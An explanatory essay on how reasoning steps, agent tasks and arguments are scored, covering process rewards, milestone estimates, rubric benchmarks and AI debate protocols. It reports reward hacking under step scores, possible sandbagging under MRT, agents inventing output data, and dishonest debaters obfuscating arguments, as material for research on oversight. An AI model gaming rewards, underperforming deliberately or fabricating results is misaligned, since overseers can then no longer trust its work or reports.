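Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. Rewarding correctness wouldn't measure this, because a correct step may contribute nothing and a mistaken one may help the system find the right approach. Rewarding the chance of success after a step would give that step credit for earlier ones. A search that keeps the partial solutions most likely to succeed may keep one whose last step lowered its chance by 5 points from a strong position, and drop one whose last step raised its chance by 20 points from a weak one.

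To estimate the chance, trainers have a model complete the solution many times from the same point. Setlur and colleagues call this model the *prover* and show that it should differ from the model being trained. The usual training method already compares each action with the average result from the same position, so rewarding progress estimated from the trained model's own completions pushes training in the same direction as before.

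The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak. A strong prover can solve the problem equally well before and after a step that merely restates the question, and it can often recover from bad steps, so nearly every step appears to make no progress. A very weak prover has the same problem because it fails after every step. Setlur and colleagues often used the best of several attempts by the original model as the prover. If a step raises the chance that one attempt succeeds from 10 to 20 percent, it raises the chance that at least one of four succeeds from 34 to 59 percent. With 32 attempts, the chance rises only from 97 to almost 100 percent.

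If training credited a step with every change in the prover's estimate from that step on, those changes would add up to the final result minus the estimate before the step. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own change, in addition to the model's own chance of success. A useful step therefore gets some credit even in a solution that fails, which encourages the model to explore. But this gives up the shaping guarantee, because the prover's estimate may rise after a step that doesn't help the model in training. Their theorem on improvement therefore requires a prover whose estimates distinguish well between the model's steps without ranking them too differently from the model's own chances of success.

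They tested the method on maths problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Searching with rewards for progress was more than 8 percent more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. In training, which they tried on the two smaller models, rewards for progress raised accuracy by more than 6 percent and required only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best in training even for the 9-billion-parameter model, so a useful prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train.

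*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) also rewards changes in the chance of success, but penalizes length. It divides a solution into segments and estimates the chance at each boundary by having the model answer immediately, several times. It then multiplies the estimate after a segment by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. If the chance stays at 0.80, a long segment loses 0.08. If it stays at 0.10, the segment loses only 0.01, so the model can explore with little penalty while its chance of success is low. With the length penalty, the rewards no longer cancel, but they have a weight of only 0.3, so every correct solution still scores higher than every incorrect one.

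On three small models and five sets of maths problems, SHAPE raised accuracy by about 3 points over training on final answers and used about 30 percent fewer tokens. When Ai and colleagues let the factor fall to 0.7, the models avoided the penalty by cutting their reasoning short, and accuracy dropped.

An earlier method, MRT, gives each segment a bonus equal to the final result minus the chance of success before that segment. Ai and colleagues warn that this could reward "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately gets into trouble to recover later. Suppose a correct solution has two segments. If the chance of success is 0.50 before each segment, both bonuses are 0.50. If the first segment lowers the chance to 0.10, the second bonus rises to 0.90.

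The extra 0.40 is an incentive only if training adds the bonuses together. If each bonus affects only its own segment, as in the formula Ai and colleagues give for MRT, the segment that caused the trouble gets no benefit from the recovery. They found that segments that lowered the chance of success increased suddenly late in MRT training, but became steadily rarer under SHAPE. That could be sandbagging, but unstable training could produce the same pattern.

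### Sums, products and minimums

We can also use a process reward model's scores to rank whole solutions, and the ranking depends on how we combine the scores. Suppose each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are correct.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps: 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 | 2.58 | 0.60 | 0.588 |
| The same with ten padding steps at 0.99 | 12.48 | 0.60 | 0.532 |
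| Ten steps at 0.93 | 9.30 | 0.93 | 0.484 |

The sum rewards padding, which has no effect on the minimum. The product is the probability that every step is correct, so unlike the minimum, it reflects small doubts that build up over a long solution.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of the steps' probabilities. Its model estimates the chance that each step is the first to make a correct answer unreachable, and the step's reward is the logarithm of the chance that it isn't. As with the log score, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability for the whole solution. No reward can be above zero, so adding steps can't raise the total.

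In training without known answers, this method scored 77.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 71.6 percent for ordinary step scores and 76.2 percent for training on known answers. On AIME24, a harder set of 30 problems, it scored 43.3 percent, but 33.3 percent when the researchers added known answers to the reward. That difference is three problems and may be chance.

Zhang and colleagues justify their rewards with the guarantee for potential-based shaping, but that guarantee doesn't cover training without known answers. In that case, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the reward model's final estimate, and nothing corrects that estimate if it is wrong. In Hanson's market, by contrast, the actual outcome always determines the last payment.

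*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses *implicit process rewards*, which need no step labels, as a way to get frequent rewards when such labels are hard to obtain. Trainers compare a reference language model with one trained to prefer correct solutions. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If the trained model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.693, 0 and 0.405. They add up to 1.099, the logarithm of the ratio of the whole text's probabilities, 0.18 to 0.06.

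Trainers can fit this total to the final answer alone, but it doesn't determine how much credit each step should get, since rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total as 3 and −2. Zhang and colleagues used an implicit reward model to guide a step-by-step search, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the largest search, it scored 52.6 percent on MATH500, compared with 60.1 for ordinary step scores and 64.1 for their own method. They tested their own versions of the rival methods, but the result is what one would expect if the totals were better than the credit for single steps.

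Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace the sum with the minimum in *Stop Summation*. They report that earlier researchers usually chose among finished solutions by the lowest step score but trained models on the sum. In their method, PURE, the worst step determines the reward for that step and all earlier ones, and later steps get nothing. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems. Some runs used only step scores, some used only known answers, and some used step scores for every problem and known answers for a tenth of them.

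Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed at training step 25. The sum gave high rewards to solution steps that planned and low rewards to those that attempted the solution, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average over five sets of problems had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. When the minimum score replaced the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and runs with step scores matched the accuracy of runs trained on known answers in about 30 percent as many training steps.

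Cheng and colleagues report final averages of 48.3 percent for known answers alone, 49.3 for step scores alone and 53.3 for the mixture, but the five results they list for step scores average 48.3. Almost all of the mixture's advantage comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems where it scored 82.5 percent and the other two methods each scored 60. On the other four sets, the three methods average between 45.3 and 46.0 percent. The experiment is good evidence that the minimum prevents an early collapse, but weak evidence that it produces better final models than known answers do.

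Using the minimum only delayed the point at which the model exploited the step scores. At about training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what comes later, so it gave these answers high scores even though no solution followed. The mixture avoided this because an empty reply fails the check against a known answer. But in a run on another model with the step scores doubled, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that ended in a correct answer.

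The 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* repeats the finding about sums and warns that every extra reward component gives the model something else to exploit.

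## Tasks made of steps that are right or wrong

In factored cognition, and in most tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser), nobody states a probability. A worker or a machine completes a step, and a grader marks it right or wrong. Probabilities matter again when an overseer wants to know how often a system will complete the whole task. If every step has to succeed,

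P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(last step given all the others)

where each P is a chance of success. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, as with the log score. But many people report a simpler number, the share of steps that a system gets right, and that number can be very misleading.

Suppose System X gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the other steps. It completes 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of tasks with 20 steps. System Y gets every step right in 90 percent of tasks and none in the rest, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the instructions. X gets more steps right, 95 percent against 90, but Y completes two and a half times as many tasks.

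A system that gets 95 percent of steps right could complete anywhere from none to 95 percent of its 20-step tasks. It completes none if every task contains exactly one mistake, and 95 percent if all the mistakes fall in the same 5 percent of tasks. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right could complete anywhere from 80 to 99 percent of these tasks.

### Averages, products, minimums and weighted sums

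An overseer who knows how often a system succeeds at each step can combine these rates in several ways.

| Combination of the 20 step rates | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Product of the overall rates | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Product of the rates given success so far | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Share of tasks completed | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Only multiplying the conditional rates gives the right result for both systems. Y gets the second step right in 90 percent of all tasks, but in 100 percent of the tasks where it got the first step right. Multiplying the overall rates treats Y's failures on the 20 steps as independent, when they happen together.

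The product suits a chain in which each step is necessary, such as a long calculation. The minimum is an upper limit on the share of tasks completed, since a system can't complete the task more often than it passes the hardest step. The minimum equals that share when the steps fail together, as Y's do. If a grader marks each step of one finished piece of work as 1 or 0, the product and the minimum are both 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

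An average suits a collection of separate jobs. Someone who translates 19 of 20 letters correctly has done about 95 percent of the work, and a weighted sum can be used if some letters matter more than others. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the overseer should instead multiply their chances of failure and subtract the result from one. Three such routes that each work half the time give an 87.5 percent chance of success.

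*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test with 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each, and considers the chance that several attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent passes every task 90 percent of the time, five attempts all succeed 59 percent of the time. If it always passes 90 percent of the tasks and never passes the others, five attempts all succeed on 90 percent of the tasks. The tester therefore has to work out the chance for each task before averaging. The test compares the final state of a database with the correct one instead of marking steps, so an agent also fails if it makes a change that nobody asked for, which a list of required steps could miss.

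### Estimating rare successes from milestones

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated how often an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, when complete successes are too rare to count. In their *milestone method*, the tester divides the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. The tester starts the agent at each milestone as if it had passed the earlier ones, records how often it passes that milestone, and multiplies these rates to get the estimate.

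Suppose there are three milestones and the agent passes each one 10 percent of the time, so it completes one task in a thousand. In 100 complete runs, the tester has a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes. With 100 runs at each milestone, where each run covers only a third of the task, the tester can expect ten successes per milestone. The standard deviation of the estimated success rate for the whole task falls from 0.0032 to 0.0005.

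*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that milestones never make the estimate less precise if the agent must pass all of them in order. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the exact formula leads to the same conclusion.

They also tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete often enough to measure directly. Each task had two to eight milestones, and they did 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. They started each later milestone from one of the agent's own successful runs. They graded the complete runs twice, once requiring the right answer at every milestone and once checking only the final answer.

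| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a program | 0.364 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Following puzzles through folders | 0.392 | 0.460 | 0.790 |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 0.556 | 0.580 | 0.910 |
| Analysing food sales | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.950 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.582 |

The milestone estimates were close to the rates under strict grading, and only one of those rates fell outside its estimate's 97.5 percent confidence interval. But the estimates were too low for final answers, by 14 percentage points on average and 40 at worst. For seven of the ten tasks, the actual final-answer rate was above the interval.

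The product estimates the chance of success by one particular route, but the agents often reached the right answer another way. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order. They expect larger errors on work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the faults in any order. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate here, because it makes a risky agent look safe.

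Phuong and colleagues used another method for tasks that the agent couldn't complete even with milestones. The model suggests several next actions, sorted by the probability it gives them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If that is suggestion number i, the tester multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is one half even when the first suggestion is good, so every easy step shrinks the estimate. One of the ten tasks, which had eight milestones, was to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded 96 percent of the time, but the estimate was 0.004, or about (1/2)^8. The estimate was so low because the factors weren't chances of success.

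### When every test run fails

If an agent passes no milestone in testing, the product of the observed pass rates is zero, but that doesn't prove the agent will always fail. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such a record shows about an agent that can try many times. They use one of the DeepMind tests, in which the agent failed ten times at each of four milestones.

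If the agent had an 8.8 percent chance of passing each milestone, it would have a 2.5 percent chance of failing all forty times. A tester who wants 97.5 percent confidence therefore can't rule out such an agent. Its chance of passing four milestones in a row would be 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006.

How much this matters depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record guarantees that its chance of finishing is at most 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record guarantees that limit for only 10 attempts.

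These guarantees assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test can't check this assumption, and that a hidden shared cause would make it false. Suppose a system's password has leaked in 5 percent of the places where someone might use the agent, and the agent always succeeds there and always fails elsewhere. Tests of two milestones in randomly chosen places give 5 percent for each, which multiply to 0.25 percent. But the agent completes the task 5 percent of the time, because the two successes occur together, as System Y's do.

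### Rubric trees

Many benchmarks for long research tasks give partial credit with a *rubric tree*, which divides a task into requirements, each of these into smaller ones, and so on. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses such trees for 20 machine learning papers whose experiments an AI agent has to repeat without seeing the original code. The trees have 8,316 *leaves* in total, which are the smallest requirements and are graded pass or fail. Each larger requirement gets the weighted average of the scores for its parts, and the score at the top is the agent's score for the paper.

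A leaf's weight in the final score is its share of its parent multiplied by the share of each branch above it. If implementing the method counts for 60 percent of a paper, training a model is one of four equal parts of that, and a leaf is one of two equal parts of the training, the leaf counts for 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 7.5 percent. The final score is therefore a weighted sum of the leaf scores. Splitting a leaf into ten smaller ones doesn't change how much its branch counts, unlike splitting a question under the Brier score.

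The leaves check whether the code looks right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Matching results would be enough to show success, but Starace and colleagues included the other two checks so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. The best agent in their main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent overall. It passed 35.4 percent of the requirements for code, 1.8 percent of those for running it and 0.7 percent of those for results, so almost all of its credit came from code that hadn't reproduced anything. People with doctoral training in machine learning showed a similar pattern. Their best attempts on three of the papers scored 72.4 percent for code, 20.4 percent for running it and 8.9 percent for results.

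An agent could also average 21 percent by reproducing about a fifth of the papers perfectly and failing at the rest, and that agent would be much more useful. Separate scores for each paper would show the difference. Within a single paper, the tree doesn't record exactly which earlier requirements a later one depends on, and Starace and colleagues suggest adding a map of these dependencies.

The weights can also change the result greatly. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) had agents reproduce calculations from 30 physics papers. Understanding the method counted for 5 percent of the score, the code for 30, the accuracy of the data for 60 and delivering all the required files for 5. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78, 43, 21 and 92 percent on these parts, for a total of 34. Equal weights would have given it 58.5. DeepSeek V3.2 had the least accurate data of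 the six agents but came fourth overall because its scores on the other parts made up for it.

Qiu and colleagues also counted complete successes, meaning runs that scored above 90 percent on each of the four parts. A high score on one part therefore can't make up for a low score on another. No agent had a complete success.

More recent agents do better. In *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026), Wu, Tu and colleagues tested ten agents on 93 papers from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. They reran each agent's work from scratch and scored only what the rerun produced.

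| Agent's model | Average score (%) | Papers fully reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59.1 | 14.0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2 | 12.9 |
| Opus 5 | 52.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8 | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3 fully reproduced seven papers, as many as Opus 5, although its average score was almost 12 points lower. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fully reproduced two more papers than Qwen3.8-Max despite a slightly lower average. Differences of two papers may be chance, but they show that the number of papers fully reproduced and the average score can rank models differently.

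Good early steps often didn't lead to a good result. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80 percent both on building the scientific model and on running it, but only 53 of these (17.4 percent) fully reproduced the paper. Most of the others failed to produce enough evidence for the paper's claim.

Wu and colleagues count a paper as fully reproduced if the weighted sum is above 90 percent. An agent can therefore fail a requirement with a weight of 5 percent and still pass, even if the whole result depends on it. But requiring every leaf would reject good work whenever the grader made a mistake. Suppose an agent meets all of a rubric's 100 requirements, and the grader wrongly fails one requirement in a hundred on average. The weighted sum would drop by about one point, but a rule that requires every leaf would reject the agent's work 63 percent of the time. Real graders are less accurate.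 The AI judge that Starace and colleagues used agreed with human experts on about 83 percent of leaves.

Some faults should cancel all other credit. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes a test in which a judge gives each attempt to reproduce a claim a single score. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, 6 or 7 counts as a partial one, and an agent that breaks the rules of honest work gets zero. With a weighted sum, an agent that invented its data could still earn most of the marks for well-organised code. Qiu and colleagues found agents making up output data to satisfy the required format.

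### Putting the pieces back together

Even if every subanswer is right, the step that combines them can go wrong. A standard test for language models includes the question of whether the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members. Suppose the true numbers are three and four. A model could find both numbers and then wrongly answer yes. It could also get both numbers wrong, giving two and five, and correctly answer no.

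The chance of a right answer is therefore

P(pieces right) × P(combined correctly) + P(some piece wrong) × P(answer right anyway)

where the second and fourth chances are conditional on the pieces being right or wrong. Suppose a model answers five subquestions, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and combines right subanswers correctly 97 percent of the time. All five are right 77 percent of the time. If the final answer can't be right by luck, the model succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the question is yes-or-no and wrong pieces still lead to the right answer half the time, it succeeds 86 percent of the time. An overseer who grades only the five subquestions would report 77 percent in both cases.

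In the freon task that Højmark and colleagues used, the agent gave the right final answer in 91 percent of runs but met every milestone in only 58 percent. So in about a third of runs, it succeeded despite a wrong or missing intermediate answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests how splitting a question affects accuracy and the link between the steps and the answer, using an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In "factored decomposition", the model writes a list of subquestions and answers each one in a separate session, without seeing the original question. It then fills these answers into the remaining subquestions and continues until it can answer the original question from the collected subanswers. The paper compares this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and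 with a version in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single session.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Final answers changed by mistakes in the steps (%) | Accuracy lost to a biased prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Subquestions in one session | 85.6 | 28.7 | 16.0 |
| Subquestions in separate sessions | 81.8 | 33.6 | 3.6 |

For the third column, the researchers inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning before it gave its final answer. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the answer hardly ever changed, so the written steps often weren't what produced it. Marking those steps would reveal little about why the model answered as it did. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Splitting the question made the reasoning more faithful by this measure, though about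 two thirds of the answers still didn't change, and some of the mistakes may not have mattered to them.

The last column shows the effect of prompts that push the model towards a wrong answer, for example because the user suggests one. Separate sessions gave the most protection, since the model usually couldn't see the suggestion while answering a subquestion. A single session gave less protection than ordinary reasoning.

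Writing subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and answering them in separate sessions lowered it by another 3.8. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from missing context. A worker who can't see what a subquestion is for may find it unclear, and can't notice when it is the wrong question. Factored cognition depends on this separation, so it takes the larger loss. Newer models may lose less, but the trade-off doesn't depend only on the model's strength, because hiding the original question removes useful context along with the bias.

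### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer from a language model, such as a biography or a proof, may contain dozens of claims. One way to make it more reliable is to score each claim and delete those with low scores. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can leave the answer incoherent or incomplete. Deleting a doubtful date from a biography does little harm, but if the fourth step of a ten-step proof is deleted, the other nine may all be correct and still not prove the conclusion.

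Their method keeps or rejects the answer as a whole. Another language model rates each claim from 0 to 1, assuming the earlier claims are all correct, and the program multiplies the ratings. If the ratings were accurate conditional probabilities, the product would be the chance that the whole answer is correct. Someone who accepts a 10 percent risk of error could then keep only answers with a product of at least 0.90.

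Multiplying the ratings gives longer answers lower scores. Ten claims rated 0.98 each score 0.82, but thirty score 0.55. The lower score is right if the user needs every claim to be true, but a reader of a biography might prefer thirty claims with one error to ten claims with none. For that reader, the number of correct claims would be a better measure.

In practice, the ratings aren't accurate probabilities, so a cut-off of 0.90 doesn't guarantee a 10 percent risk. Emmenegger and colleagues choose the cut-off using test questions with known answers. They draw several answers to each question, count the errors that remain at each cut-off, and pick a cut-off that keeps the average risk below the target by a safety margin. The model can decline to answer, which counts as no error. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each answer.

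They tested the method on biographies and maths problems. It met the same error target as deleting claims did, but its answers were more useful, especially where the claims depended heavily on one another.

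## Debate: rewarding probabilities on subclaims

Someone can rate every claim in a biography or a short proof, but some arguments contain too many claims for anyone to rate them all. In debate, a judge checks a single claim, which the debaters select through their moves. Whether this grades the whole argument fairly depends on how the debaters find that claim and how they are rewarded for it.

### One subclaim decides the whole reward

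The prime-counting example from Irving and colleagues is a *recursive debate*. One system keeps splitting whichever subclaim its opponent challenges, and the rest of the argument is set aside. Narrowing a range of a billion numbers to one takes about 30 halvings. The judge then rules on the last subclaim, and the winner gets the entire reward.

If only one of a thousand steps is false, a judge who checks one step at random will miss it 999 times in a thousand. An opponent who knows which step is false can point the judge to it.

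Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. But they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, which means the opponent always finds the false subclaim.

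The method is less natural for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, since any one piece can be doubtful even if the conclusion is right. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater was overconfident in it.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (2020), describes trials in which they rewarded human debaters for the probabilities they gave to subclaims. Giving the win to whoever came closer on a subclaim would reward exaggeration, as a prize for the best forecast does, so they used the expected value of a proper score instead. If a subclaim has a 98 percent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 percent has an expected log penalty of 0.184, compared with 0.098 for one who says 98 percent.

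They also made the probabilities conditional. Suppose an opponent's argument needs both A and B, and the honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false, but not which. If the debater gave each claim 50 percent separately, multiplying the two would suggest a 25 percent chance that both are true. Giving 50 percent to A and 0 percent to B given A correctly makes that chance zero.

### Flaws that neither side can find

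Barnes and Christiano's debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew too little physics to solve them. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake, a difficulty known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their example from formal logic shows how to make such an argument. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two subclaims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each subclaim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. An opponent who has to guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding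 it.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, because an honest argument may also need dozens of steps that must all hold, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one is wrong without saying which. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano worked out, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

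Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate between two systems. The *prover* makes an argument, and the *estimator* only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw in the argument. The paper first appeared in June 2025, and a corrected version followed in July 2026.

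1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The prover earns a small opening reward, which on average is proportional to the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's current probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim that the prover split.
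4. The prover earns a reward if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. When the subclaim is simple enough, a human judges it. The verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false, takes the place of the new probability.

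The average reward in each round is

reward = stake × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The protocol itself replaces the new probability with a random draw from the estimator's probabilities, which gives the same average.

Each round before the last tests whether the estimator's answers about one claim are coherent, and the human check tests the last answer against the truth. The prover has to supply the evidence for that check without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the point under dispute.

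Each round moves to a different claim, so these rewards don't cancel from one round to the next. For example, one round may end with a probability of 0 for the main claim, and the next may begin with 0.75 for one of its subclaims. The payments in Hanson's market look similar, but each participant's loss cancels against the next one's because every estimate is about the same question.

### Why the stakes have to grow

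The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round and is highest for the human check. This factor reflects how much an error can shrink as it passes from a claim to its subclaims.

Suppose the question is whether most of twelve studies find that a drug works, and eight of them do. The honest prover answers yes, while a dishonest estimator gives a probability of 0. When the estimator must then give a probability for each study, it can claim that exactly two of the eight favourable studies are flawed but that it doesn't know which two. This is consistent with its first answer, because it would leave the studies split six to six. Yet the estimator then gives each favourable study a probability of 0.75, which is wrong by only 0.25.

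Suppose each study's result depends in turn on a similar majority of twelve smaller checks. The estimator can then spread the error of 0.25 over these checks, so that it is wrong by only 0.0625 about each. Every round divides the error by 4, so in this case ρ is 4.

If the opening stake is 1, the stakes for the next three rounds are 4, 16 and 64. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues divide them all by 64, so that the largest is 1.) The estimator gains 1 from its lie at the start, because the prover misses its opening reward. The table shows what the estimator loses when the lie is discovered.

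| Round in which the lie comes to light | Remaining error | Loss if every stake is 1 | Loss if the stakes are 4, 16 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the main claim | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Check on one study | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Human check | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 4 |

Growing stakes ensure that the estimator always loses more by lying than it gains, however long it postpones the truth. If the stakes were equal, it would lie at the start, stay consistent for as long as it could and lose almost nothing at the end. The honest prover only has to tell the truth and keep choosing the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest off.

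### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Now suppose the prover is dishonest. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover claims that a large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. The prover divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Both systems can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten subclaims must be false. But no one knows an efficient way to find the factor, and much of internet security depends on that being hard.

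In recursive debate, the opponent would have to name the interval and would be wrong nine times in ten. The prover could then divide the chosen interval again.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each of its ten subclaims 0.9, while being certain that exactly one subclaim is false. If it treated the subclaims as independent, the probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That would contradict the 0 it gave the main claim, and a prover that had answered "too low" could collect 0.35 times the stake.

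The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say whether 0.9 is too low or too high. If it picks a subclaim at random and says "too low", the truth is 0.1 higher nine times in ten and 0.9 lower one time in ten, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also has an expected gain of zero. The prover also misses the opening reward, because the estimator gave the prover's answer zero probability of being right.

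The prover could profit if it knew more than the estimator. It could gain 0.1 times the stake by choosing an interval it had ruled out, or 0.9 times the stake if it knew which interval contained the factor. The theory therefore lets the estimator use anything the prover could work out.

### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d rounds of splitting, using the scale on which the largest stake is 1.

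*Completeness* means that an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does, provided the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable (a condition defined below). With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting (d = 2), this minimum is 1/64.

*Soundness* concerns any prover, including one that obfuscates. Some estimator with limited extra computing power can keep the prover's average reward to at most

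(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η (eta) is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that is right 90 percent of the time can therefore expect at most 0.9/64 plus the margin, less than an honest one that is always right. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some test based on the prover's abilities can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities so that it no longer can. They show that a limited number of adjustments is enough to make every such test fail. Nobody could carry out the adjustments, because they require the true answers, but the resulting estimator is small. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would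 find it.

Together, the two results imply that honesty wins in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

The theorem's conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, it guarantees that the prover answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly only if stability holds on all but about one question in 6,400, and the prover can answer every subclaim on all but about one question in 6,400. These are sufficient conditions, so training might still work when they fail.

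### Stability, and why strict chains gain nothing

An argument is *stable* if small errors in the subclaims can't cause a much larger error in the conclusion. More exactly, suppose someone assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and is wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if they are then wrong about the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold at every claim the debate might visit.

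The twelve studies are a small version of the paper's majority example, in which two thirds of the published studies support a drug. However many studies there are, overturning the majority takes a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4.

Now take a strict chain, in which the conclusion is true only if all q subclaims are true. Suppose someone says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. They are wrong about each subclaim with probability 1/q and certainly wrong about the conclusion, so ρ is at least q. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of the individual errors, so ρ can't be larger than q and must equal it.

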